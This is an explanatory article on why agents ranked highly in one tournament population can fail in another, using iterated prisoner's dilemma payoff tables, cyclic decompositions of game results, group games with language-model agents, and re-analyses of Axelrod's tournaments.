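# Proxy failure in multi-agent evaluation: why agents that win in one population fail in another

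## What a tournament score measures

Multi-agent evaluation tests computer agents by having them play with or against one another. An agent here is any program that makes choices in a game, from a one-line rule to a trained neural network. Usually, each agent plays a number of others, and the organiser ranks the agents by their average points.

An agent's average score depends on which agents it met. If the organiser changes the field, the averages change and the ranking can too. Proxy failure in multi-agent evaluation occurs when someone picks an agent for its results in one group, but the agent then has to work in a different group and does badly there. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), a paper on simulated football players that learn by playing, attributes the difficulty to the objective itself. The other agents implicitly define good play, so the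 best behaviour may differ greatly between sets of opponents.

Rock, paper, scissors is enough to show it. A player who always shows rock will get a high Elo rating if the organiser simply enters more scissors players, as *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out. (Elo is the rating system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings should predict how often one beats the other.)

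### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has become the foundation for most research on cooperation between self-interested players, according to *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

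A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. The definition in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) also requires the payoff for mutual cooperation to be higher than the average of the best and worst payoffs. Here 3 is more than 2.5, so two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

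In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what has happened. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing each move based on the history so far. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Always Cooperate and Always Defect make the same move every round, regardless of the history.

Suppose a match lasts ten rounds. Two Tit for Tat players always cooperate with each other, so each scores 30, as do Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate when they meet. Against Always Defect, Tit for Tat scores nothing in round one and then defects for the remaining nine rounds, so it finishes with 9 points and Always Defect with 14. Always Defect scores 5 points a round against Always Cooperate, 50 in all, but only 10 in all against a copy of itself.

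A payoff table collects these results. Its entry A(i,j) is agent i's average score against agent j. For example, the entry for Always Defect against Tit for Tat is 14.

| Score of the agent in this row | against Always Cooperate | against Tit for Tat | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

### Terms for who plays whom

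A population, or mix, is the set of agents that an agent meets and the share of each, such as 80% Always Cooperate, 10% Tit for Tat and 10% Always Defect. In a round robin tournament, every entrant plays every other, so these three strategies would play three pairings, plus three matches between copies if the organiser wants them. This format sets the population, because every entrant meets every other equally often. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022), which ran sixteen game-playing agents through such tournaments, notes that each agent's result is against a uniform mixture of the other fifteen. Those equal shares need not match how common each type of agent is elsewhere.

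In self-play, an agent plays with or against copies of itself, as when two Tit for Tat programs score 30 each. Many learning agents train this way, which can make their scores hard to interpret. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) explains that the opponent gets stronger as the agent does, so a plot of the scores may show no progress. The paper therefore scores each training run in games against opponents from all eight runs.

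In cross-play, an agent plays with or against agents that other people built or that came from a separate training run. One example is a match between one programmer's Tit for Tat and another's Always Defect. Good results in self-play do not guarantee good results in cross-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) studies a seven-player board game of alliances, played without messages. It cites an earlier finding that two agents, trained independently and equally well, may each look very weak in a population made up of copies of the other, because they learned incompatible ways of playing.

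A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mix of opponents. In a match of exactly ten rounds, the best response to Always Cooperate is Always Defect, which scores 50 points. The best response to Tit for Tat scores 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when Tit for Tat can no longer retaliate.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Two Always Defect players are in equilibrium, since either one would get 0 points instead of 1 in any round in which it cooperated. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for the Axelrod software library, which runs such tournaments, finds the same equilibrium for a single round by checking the best response to each move. Two Tit for Tat players in a ten-round match are not in equilibrium, because either one could gain 2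 points by defecting in the last round. Axelrod describes how this argument extends backwards from the last round. If both players will defect in round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. Cooperation can avoid this outcome only when the players do not know which round is the last.

An equilibrium strategy does not necessarily score well in a tournament. Always Defect is an equilibrium strategy of the ten-round game, but it can finish well behind Tit for Tat, depending on which other strategies are entered.

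### Three strategies in two populations

An agent's expected score in a population is the average of its row in the payoff table, with each entry weighted by the share of that opponent. If x(j) is the share of agent j, then

score of i = the sum over all j of x(j) × A(i,j).

In a population of 80% Always Cooperate, 10% Tit for Tat and 10% Always Defect, Always Defect scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 42.4, and Tit for Tat scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 9 = 27.9. If Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat swap shares, Always Defect's score falls to 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2, and Tit for Tat's stays at 27.9.

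| Average score per match | 80% Always Cooperate, 10% Tit for Tat, 10% Always Defect | 10% Always Cooperate, 80% Tit for Tat, 10% Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Tit for Tat | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Always Defect | 42.4 | 17.2 |

The strategies are the same in both columns, but their opponents differ. The reversal comes entirely from the bottom row, because Always Defect earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a player that retaliates, while the other two strategies earn 30 against either.

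If c, t and d are the population shares of Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect, subtracting Always Defect's row of the payoff table from Tit for Tat's gives Tit for Tat a lead of 16t − 20c − d. With d fixed at 10%, Tit for Tat leads as long as Always Cooperate makes up less than about 40% of the population. A tester who samples opponents from a population with 45% Always Cooperate will therefore rank Always Defect first, while one who samples from a population with 35% will rank Tit for Tat first.

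Adding more strategies to a tournament does not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that no strategy for the iterated game would score highest among every possible group of competitors. Unconditional defection does best against strategies that ignore history, but it does worse than unconditional cooperation against strategies that cooperate until their opponent defects and then defect forever. Axelrod similarly concludes that the value of strategic advice depends on the exact conditions in which the player will use the strategy, as well as on the strategy itself.

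Trained agents have the same problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* warns that an agent built as a best response to agents that learned by imitating human games may do particularly well against those imitators and less well against everyone else. Its head-to-head win rate against an imitator would then be a poor guide to its general strength.

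### Goodhart's law, proxy and target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people lean on it for purposes of control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is later and more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy is the quantity that people can measure and act on, and the target, in the sense used from here on, is the quantity that they actually care about. (The famous wording uses "target" the other way round, for the number that people try to push up.)

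In a multi-agent test, the proxy is an agent's score against the test population, the mix of agents the evaluators chose. The target is its score against the deployment population, the mix it will meet in use. Suppose a developer runs the three strategies in the population of mostly Always Cooperate, picks Always Defect because it scored 42.4 points, and releases it where most of the others play Tit for Tat. The 42.4 is accurate for the test population, but in deployment Always Defect will average 17.2, and Tit for Tat would have averaged 27.9.

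In this example, a single choice between finished strategies caused the failure. Goodhart's law also covers cases in which developers train or redesign agents to raise the score, and the resulting failures come in several kinds. Such tuning is easier when developers know the test population. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of ways to test AI systems, considers using standardised opponents, which would make results from separate competitions comparable, but notes that developers can specialise their systems to opponents they know.

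*Pick Your Battles* (2021) starts from the premise that an agent's performance in a game with several players can only be defined relative to an opponent. It then describes one candidate for an absolute measure, the agent's worst result against any possible opponent, which would not depend on the choice of population. The set of all possible opponents is too large to test, so in practice testers have to use a finite set of evaluators, and the result is only as good as the evaluators' ability to find each agent's weaknesses.

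Even an exact worst-case score wouldn't show which strategy does best in a particular population. In the payoff table above, the worst results are 0 for Always Cooperate, 9 for Tit for Tat and 10 for Always Defect, so Always Defect ranks first. Someone who expects to face Tit for Tat players would lose more than 10 points a match by following that ranking.

The Diplomacy researchers fixed a set of baseline agents, added one new agent at a time, and filled the seven seats of each game at random from the resulting population. Because they tested each new agent separately, the new agents could not affect one another's scores. This makes the scores comparable, but they still depend on which baseline agents the researchers chose.

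### Three errors that look similar

A score can mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with the population, and the remedies differ.

A score can be unreliable because it comes from too few matches. The three strategies above never play at random, so one match is enough to fill each entry of their payoff table. A program that flips a coin in every round averages 40 points over ten rounds against Always Cooperate, but a single match can give it anything from 30 to 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Averaging over a hundred matches reduces the typical error to about 0.3. Organisers have long repeated their tests for this reason. *Notes on Axelrod’s Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) reports that the first of Axelrod's tournaments ran five times to smooth out random effects, and the Diplomacy researchers played 1,000 games for each agent they tested.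 Repetition brings a score closer to its true average in the test population, but it would never move the 42.4 points of Always Defect towards 17.2.

A tournament can also pick the wrong agent because it uses the wrong scoring rule, even when the test population matches the deployment population exactly. Tit for Tat can only draw a match or lose it by a little, so if the organiser counted wins instead of points, it would score zero and Always Defect would come first in both populations above. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) treat the criterion for success, the population of contestants and the format as separate decisions in the design of a tournament. They ranked the entrants in Axelrod's first tournament by points and by wins, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.103, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a larger tournament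 in 2004, with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

A tournament score may also not carry over when the rules of the game change. The standard example is noise, where moves are sometimes altered by accident. If two Tit for Tat players meet for ten rounds and one defects by accident in round three, the other defects in round four, the first retaliates in round five, and they take turns defecting until the end. Each finishes with 26 points instead of 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a long match with any constant error rate below one half, the average score for two such players falls towards that of two players who choose at random, which is 2.25 points a round with these payoffs. In one tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, Tit for Tat finished sixth out of twenty-one.

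Changing the mix of agents in a population changes only the weights on the entries in the payoff table, so a tester who has the full table can calculate scores for any new mix of the same agents without playing another match. Noise changes the entries themselves, so it requires new matches, as does adding an opponent that isn't in the table.

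## When a ranking can and cannot survive a change of population: the mathematics

Whether a new mix of the same opponents can reverse the order of two agents depends only on those two agents' rows in the payoff table. Let D(j) = A(i,j) − A(k,j), the number of points by which agent i does better than agent k against opponent j. With x(j) again as the share of opponent j, subtracting one agent's score from the other's gives

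lead of i over k = the sum over all j of x(j) × D(j).

The lead is an average of the differences D(j), weighted by how common each opponent is.

### When one agent leads in every mix

Agent i outranks agent k in every possible mix of the listed opponents if, and only if, i scores more than k against each of them. The proof is short. Shares are never negative and add up to 1, so if every D(j) is positive, their weighted average is positive too. If D(j) is negative for even one opponent, a population made up entirely of that opponent puts k ahead, and so does any mix that contains enough of it. (If the smallest D(j) is exactly zero, the worst that can happen is a tie.)

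In such a case, game theorists say that i dominates k. In the three-strategy table, Tit for Tat nearly dominates Always Cooperate. The two score the same against each other and against their own copies, but Tit for Tat scores 9 points more against Always Defect. It therefore ranks above Always Cooperate in every mix that contains any Always Defect players. Always Defect has no such relation with either of the others. For example, it scores 20 points more than Tit for Tat when the opponent is Always Cooperate, but 16 fewer when the opponent is Tit for Tat.

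Adding an opponent to the list can break a dominance relation but cannot create one, so dominance over a long, varied list is rarer and more informative than dominance over a short one.

### How far the population can shift

Most pairs of agents have no dominance relation, but a large lead can still survive a moderate change in the mix. Suppose that i leads k by L points in the test population, and that the deployment population differs from it by a share d. This means that some opponents lose a total share of d and others gain it. In the worst case, all of the lost share belonged to the opponent with the largest D(j) and all of it goes to the opponent with the smallest. The lead then falls by d × (largest D(j) − smallest D(j)), and no other shift of the same size can reduce it by more. So i stays ahead as long as

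L > d × (largest D(j) − smallest D(j)).

When Tit for Tat made up 80% of the population and the other two strategies 10% each, it led Always Defect by 10.7 points. Tit for Tat's score minus Always Defect's is −20 against Always Cooperate, 16 against Tit for Tat and −1 against Always Defect, a range of 36. Dividing 10.7 by 36 gives a safe shift of 29.7% of the population. The worst case is a shift from Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate, which raises Always Cooperate from 10% to 39.7%, where the order reversed in the earlier calculation.

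Other shifts shrink the lead more slowly. If Always Defect players replaced the Tit for Tat players instead, the lead would shrink by 0.17 points rather than 0.36 for each percentage point of the population replaced, and the order would hold until about 63% of the population had changed. A tester who knows something about how the deployment population will differ can therefore often guarantee the order over a larger shift than the worst-case rule allows.

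The rule also works with some measurement error. If each entry in the table could be wrong by up to e points, the lead in any mix could be wrong by up to 2e, so subtracting 2e from the measured lead before dividing is enough to account for the error.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a table

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so A(i,j) = −A(j,i). Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use a result from the mathematics of flows on networks to split any such table into two parts:

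A(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + C(i,j).

Here r(i) is a single rating for agent i, equal to the average of its row, and r(i) − r(j) is the transitive part. The remainder, C(i,j), is called the cyclic part. Every row of C averages to zero because the transitive part already accounts for the row averages.

Rock-paper-scissors is the purely cyclic case. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each row contains one win, one loss and one draw, so all three ratings are zero and C is the whole table. In the opposite case, the first agent beats the second by 1, the second beats the third by 1, and the first beats the third by 2. The ratings are 1, 0 and −1, their differences reproduce every entry, and C is zero.

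Putting this split into the formula for D(j) shows why it matters for changes of population:

D(j) = r(i) − r(k) + C(i,j) − C(k,j).

If the cyclic part is zero, D(j) is the same for every opponent j, and i leads k by r(i) − r(k) in every population. Otherwise, r(i) − r(k) is the exact lead in a population where all agents are equally common. The cyclic part alone determines the range in the margin rule, and therefore how quickly that lead can disappear as the population changes.

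A table can have a cyclic part even when no agents beat each other in a cycle. Adding the two tables above produces an example: the first agent beats the second by 2, the second beats the third by 2, and the first beats the third by 1. The ratings are still 1, 0 and −1, and the first agent beats both others. But the second agent beats the third by more than the first does, so it ranks first once the third makes up more than two-thirds of the population. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, distinguish transitive games, which have a consistent order of who beats whom, from additive ones, in which differences between ratings explain the results. They prove that Elo ratings fail to recover the order even in some simple transitive games.

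Real programs can produce a full cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues give the win rates of three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one using a policy network (which proposes moves). The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. If a game between copies counts as 50%, the policy version averages 60% and the value version 53% when the three are equally common. The policy version leads by nearly 7 percentage points on average, but its lead ranges from −20 to 60 points depending on the opponent, so the safe shift is only about 8% of the population. If Zen's share falls from a third to below a quarter, the value version moves ahead.

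Balduzzi and colleagues split the log-odds of winning, rather than the win rate, into a rating part and a cyclic part. If the cyclic part is zero, the higher-rated of any two agents wins more often against every opponent. It therefore ranks higher in every mix of opponents, although the size of its lead can vary.

A similar split works for the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum because two cooperators both score 30. For agents scored on a set of tasks, Balduzzi and colleagues separate each result into the agent's average skill, the task's average difficulty and a remainder. With the three opponents as the tasks, Always Defect scores about 11 points more against Always Cooperate than the averages predict, and about 13 fewer against Tit for Tat. If every remainder were zero, Always Defect would have the same rank in any mix of opponents.

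### Where cycles are most common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are concentrated at middling levels of skill. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They reason that people choose to play games in which practice improves results, so stronger players must usually beat weaker ones. Players of average strength have many different styles, each good against some styles and bad against others. Few styles work at the very top, and there are few ways to lose to everybody.

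"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves a theorem about games in which each player can convey n bits through its moves before the result is settled. For any table of wins and losses among 2^n strategies (rounded down), such a game has strategies that produce exactly that table. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its own number, reads the opponent's number from theirs, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and then plays to win or lose. In Go, two players who place stones only on their own halves of the board can exchange about 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any table of 47 strategies.

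Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play such strategies. The theorem shows that the rules of these games allow cycles, but not how common cycles are among agents that try to win, so they studied that question with experiments.

They generated about 1,000 agents for each of several small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were standard search programs, which they made stronger or weaker by changing how far ahead the programs looked, and varied further with different random seeds. Some searched for ways to lose. After building the payoff table from matches between all pairs, they sorted the agents by a procedure called Nash clustering:

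1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table, which in a zero-sum game is a mix of agents that no single agent can beat on average.
2. Put every agent that has a positive share in that mix into the first cluster.
3. Remove those agents and repeat with the rest until none remain.

If the agents form a simple ladder, each cluster contains one agent. Rock, paper and scissors all go into the same cluster, so a large cluster is a sign of cycling. In the board games, and in results from 900 agents that DeepMind trained for the video game StarCraft II, the largest clusters contained agents of middling strength.

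The evidence is weaker than the range of games suggests. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and the researchers could not guarantee that their search programs were an even sample of them. The narrow bottom of the spinning top depends on losing agents that the researchers deliberately included. The StarCraft II agents came from a process that trained new agents to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the result describes that collection of agents rather than the game. Some games did not fit the spinning-top shape at all. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, clusters kept growing as strength increased, because the best strategy is to randomise over many equivalent arrangements.

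Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same spinning-top shape in human play, using over one billion games from two online chess sites. Cluster sizes and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were. But each "strategy" in their table was a band of ratings, averaging over many people with different styles. They filled in missing results between bands with Elo predictions, which are transitive by construction. If gaps were more common at the extremes, where there are fewer players, this would remove cycles there and exaggerate the shape. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports a spinning top in that game too, using the same two measures.

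If the pattern is general, a ranking of two middling agents is less reliable in a new population than a ranking of a strong agent over a very weak one. The pattern would apply only to two-player zero-sum games, though, and a narrow top means only that the strongest agents in the sample rarely formed cycles with one another.

### Groups of more than two

When agents meet in pairs, doubling an opponent's share of the population doubles its contribution to an agent's score. This is not true in larger groups, because an agent's payoff depends on which others are present together.

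*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents playing a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute some to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability known in advance. The table gives average payoffs for two of the models when that probability was 90%.

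| Number of Gemini agents among the five other players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent | 2.00 | 2.01 | 3.81 | 2.00 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| Payoff of a Qwen3-235B agent | 2.15 | 2.18 | 2.17 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 9.52 |

A Gemini agent nearly always contributes 20 units, an equal share of the target. It keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds and an average of 2 if the group fails. Qwen agents tend to contribute nothing in the last round, and one Qwen agent is often enough to make the group miss the target. A Gemini agent's payoff therefore stays low until nearly all the other agents are Gemini agents too, and then rises steeply.

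To get a score from such a table, let π_A(k) be the average payoff of a type A agent in a group with k agents of type A, itself included. In a population of N agents, i of them type A, Huynh and colleagues draw each agent's five companions at random from the other N − 1:

score of A = the sum over k from 1 to 6 of H(k − 1) × π_A(k),

where H(m) is the probability that exactly m of the five companions are of type A. In a very large population with a share x of type A, H(m) = (5 choose m) × x^m × (1 − x)^(5−m). The score is then a polynomial in x with powers up to the fifth, where a pairwise score would be a straight line. In a population that is half Gemini and half Qwen, a straight line between 2 and 20 would give a Gemini agent 11 units. The formula gives 4.2.

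The earlier results are weaker for games played in groups. In a pairwise game, an agent that leads in two populations also leads in every mixture of them, because its lead changes linearly with the proportions. In a group game, it may fall behind in some mixtures. With the payoffs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at the same 90% risk, the formula puts GPT ahead when almost all of the other agents are GPT or almost all are Claude, but puts Claude about 0.3 units ahead when 40% are Claude. Most of these payoffs are based on ten games, so Claude's small lead could be noise. However, testing only the two extremes could not rule out such a reversal.

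The dominance condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. An agent that does better than another with every possible set of companions still leads in every population. But doing worse with one set no longer guarantees that some population will reverse the ranking, because if that set contains several types, no population will produce it every time.

The margin rule needs a larger allowance when each agent has five companions. If a share d of a large population changes, the chance that at least one of the five companions changes can be as high as 1 − (1 − d)^5, so a 10% change in the population can alter 41% of groups. In the rule, 1 − (1 − d)^5 therefore replaces d, and the range now covers all possible sets of companions.

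Population size also matters, even when the shares stay the same. If three Gemini and three Qwen agents are the whole population, they are all in one group, where the Gemini agents average 3.81 and the Qwen agents 3.73. With fifteen of each and random groups of six, the formula gives 3.8 for Gemini and 2.9 for Qwen. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations at this level of risk, where agents copied those that earned more, the process favoured Qwen in a population of six and Gemini in a population of thirty. The number of agents also affects the copying process itself, so the change in group composition may not explain all of that difference.

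Measuring a complete table is also much more work. Five models can fill six seats in 210 different combinations, ignoring seat order. Huynh and colleagues tested the 55 that contain only one or two models.

### Opponents that are not in the table

All of these guarantees apply only to the listed opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that their own ranking method is only as good as the data supplied to it.

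Even when one strategy dominates another, adding a new opponent can reverse their ranking. Consider a new strategy for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that defects in round one and cooperates in round two. In every later round, it cooperates if the other player cooperated in round two and defects otherwise. Always Cooperate ignores the first defection and scores 27 against it. Tit for Tat retaliates in round two and scores 12. Tit for Tat ranked above Always Cooperate in every earlier mix that contained Always Defect. Its lead was 0.9 points in the population of 80% Tit for Tat, and the order would reverse there if the new strategy made up about 6% of the population.

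A tester who knows nothing about the newcomers can still use the range of possible scores to limit how much they could reduce a lead. Suppose unknown opponents make up a share u of the deployment population, the listed opponents keep their relative proportions, and no two scores in a match can differ by more than W. A lead of L against the listed opponents then becomes at least (1 − u) × L − u × W, so it survives if u is less than L / (L + W). Scores in the ten-round game run from 0 to 50, so W is 50. Tit for Tat's lead of 10.7 over Always Defect is therefore guaranteed to survive if newcomers make up less than about 18% of the population, while its lead of 0.9 over Always Cooperate is guaranteed only up to about 2%.

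## Re-running Axelrod's tournaments with other entrants

Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments, held around 1980, gave Tit for Tat its reputation as a good general strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The score table of the first tournament and the program code of the second survive, so researchers can change the entrants and see whether Tit for Tat still comes first.

### The first tournament and its kingmakers

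*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament whose entrants were mostly experts in game theory. They sent in fourteen programs, and Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates half the time. Every program played 200-round matches against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by average points per match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

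Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504 points. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, or at least not until the last few rounds. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

The eight nice programs all scored close to 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven. Axelrod found that just two of those seven largely set that order. He called them kingmakers because they determined which of the leading programs won without doing well themselves.

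The more important kingmaker was Downing, a program that estimates how often its opponent cooperates after Downing has cooperated, and how often after Downing has defected. If the two figures are similar, Downing defects, since its choices seem to have little effect on the opponent. If cooperation brings more cooperation, Downing cooperates. But it starts by treating its opponent as unresponsive, so it always defects in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, responded in ways that led Downing to cooperate, and they scored 597 and 601 against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309.

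The second kingmaker was Graaskamp's program, which finished ninth. Tit for Tat scored 597 against it, and no other nice program scored more than 433.

| Program and final place | against Graaskamp | against Downing | against Random | average over 15 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat (1st) | 597 | 597 | 441 | 504.5 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi (2nd) | 310 | 601 | 573 | 500.5 |
| Nydegger (3rd) | 433 | 158 | 464 | 485.9 |
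| Friedman (7th) | 307 | 207 | 598 | 473.5 |

### Removing one program

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who entered Tit for Tat) and colleagues reprint the full score table of the first tournament. Anyone can use it to work out what would have happened without an entrant by deleting that entrant's row and column and averaging the rest. The results below are calculated from this table and are not findings of the paper.

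Over its fifteen matches Tit for Tat scored 7,568 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 7,507, so the winning margin was 61 points. Against Graaskamp's program alone, Tit for Tat had gained 287 points on its rival. Without that one program, the averages become:

- Tideman and Chieruzzi: (7,507 − 310) / 14 = 514.1
- Tit for Tat: (7,568 − 597) / 14 = 497.9

If Graaskamp's program stays and Downing leaves, a different program wins:

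- Nydegger: (7,288 − 158) / 14 = 509.3
- Tit for Tat: (7,568 − 597) / 14 = 497.9

Removing any other single program leaves Tit for Tat in first place. Removing both kingmakers drops it to last among the eight nice programs, with 490 points, and puts Nydegger's program in the lead with 515.

By the margin rule from the previous section, Tit for Tat's win was fragile. It led the runner-up by an average of 4.07 points per match. Depending on the opponent, it scored anywhere from 287 points more than the runner-up (against Graaskamp) to 132 points fewer (against Random), a range of 419. Dividing 4.07 by 419 gives a safe shift of just under 1% of the population, while a single program made up nearly 7% of the field.

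Tit for Tat scores poorly against Random because it keeps cooperating half the time with an opponent that never responds to its moves. All four outcomes of a round are then equally likely, which gives an average of 2.25 points a round, or 450 in a match. A program that always defected would score 600 on average. Friedman's program, which defects forever once its opponent has defected, scored 598. If the field had included a second copy of Random, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have won with an average of 505, ahead of Tit for Tat's 501.

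Axelrod also looked at programs that nobody had entered and found at least three that would have won. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample program, and any of them could have won by submitting it. Another was the winner of a preliminary tournament. The third was a version of Downing with a more optimistic starting assumption, and it would have averaged 542 points. He took these results as evidence that the entrants had been too competitive and not forgiving enough.

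### Changing the format or the criterion

Rapoport and colleagues tested a different format on the same scores. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, ran a round robin in each group, and sent the three winners to a final round robin. They did this for all 756,756 ways of assigning the programs to the groups. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and the program that had originally finished sixth won 24.8%.

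This formally changes the format, but much of its effect comes from changing the opponents. Nice programs took about 85% of the places in the finals. The two kingmakers, Downing and Graaskamp's program, reached 20.8% and 11.8% of the finals respectively, so at least two-thirds of the finals included neither.

The 11% figure makes Tit for Tat look worse than it was, however. The two programs that won most often seem to have done so by defecting in each of the last two rounds, which fits their scores. Against Tit for Tat, a program that does this gets 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 points, and Tit for Tat gets 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595. In a final between Tit for Tat, Nydegger's program and the sixth-placed program, counting each program's match against a copy of itself, the sixth-placed program wins with 1,796 points to the others' 1,795 each.

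The same caution applies to the round robin that Rapoport and colleagues ran among the eight nice programs. The sixth-placed program won and Tit for Tat tied for last, but all eight published totals were within 5 points of one another, at about 4,790 each. So there is strong evidence that Tit for Tat needed the kingmakers, but any evidence that another nice program was clearly better without the kingmakers has to come from the matches against the remaining five programs.

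Changing the criterion has a larger effect than either of these. If the organiser counts wins instead of points, Tit for Tat comes last. Joss comes first with 12 wins, according to a count from the published table. (The paper's text credits the 12 wins to Feld's program, which has 10 by the same count.) Joss is a version of Tit for Tat that adds an occasional unprovoked defection, and it finished twelfth on points. In one of its matches with Tit for Tat, two such defections set off so much retaliation that both programs defected in every round after the twenty-fifth. Joss won that match by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each program 600.

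### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second tournament with 62 entries, plus Random. The entrants, mostly computer hobbyists, came from six countries and had all received a detailed analysis of the first tournament. Axelrod told them only that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so programs could not plan to defect at the end. In practice, he drew five match lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

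Anatol Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again and won again. But the programs that would have won the first tournament did badly. Tit for Two Tats finished twenty-fourth, and two entries based on the improved version of Downing finished in the bottom half.

One example of what had changed is a program called Tester, which defects in the first round to see how its opponent reacts. If the opponent ever defects, Tester apologises by cooperating and plays Tit for Tat from then on. If not, it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects in every other round. Tit for Two Tats never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates. Once Tester starts alternating, it gets 8 points in every two rounds and Tit for Two Tats gets 3. Tit for Tat retaliates in round two, so Tester apologises and the two cooperate from then on.

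Axelrod attributes the result to the different lessons people drew from the first tournament. Some concluded that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. The exploitative programs lowered the forgiving programs' scores without doing well themselves, and Tester finished only forty-sixth. This is a clear case of proxy failure. Tit for Two Tats would have scored very well in the first tournament but had a mediocre score in the second, because publishing the first results had changed who entered.

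Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, it retaliates, it forgives after retaliating, and its behaviour is clear enough for other programs to recognise. He claimed that Tit for Tat is robust, not that it is the best strategy in every population, and he supported this claim with two kinds of replay.

For the first kind, Axelrod used a regression to find five entrants that could represent the whole field. A weighted sum of a program's scores against these five closely predicted its overall average, with an R² of 0.979 (1 would be a perfect prediction). He then treated the field as six blocs, one for each representative and one for the variation in scores that the five did not account for, and recalculated the tournament with each bloc in turn five times as large. Tit for Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, behind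 a program by Robert Leyland that had originally finished forty-ninth. Leyland's program cooperates at first and then tests how much it can get away with. It scored 90 points more than Tit for Tat against the representative that was given extra weight in that tournament.

In the second kind of replay, each program's share of the population grew or shrank over 1,000 generations in proportion to its score. Tit for Tat led throughout. Harrington's program had finished eighth and was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. Its share grew for about 200 generations, but by then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too.

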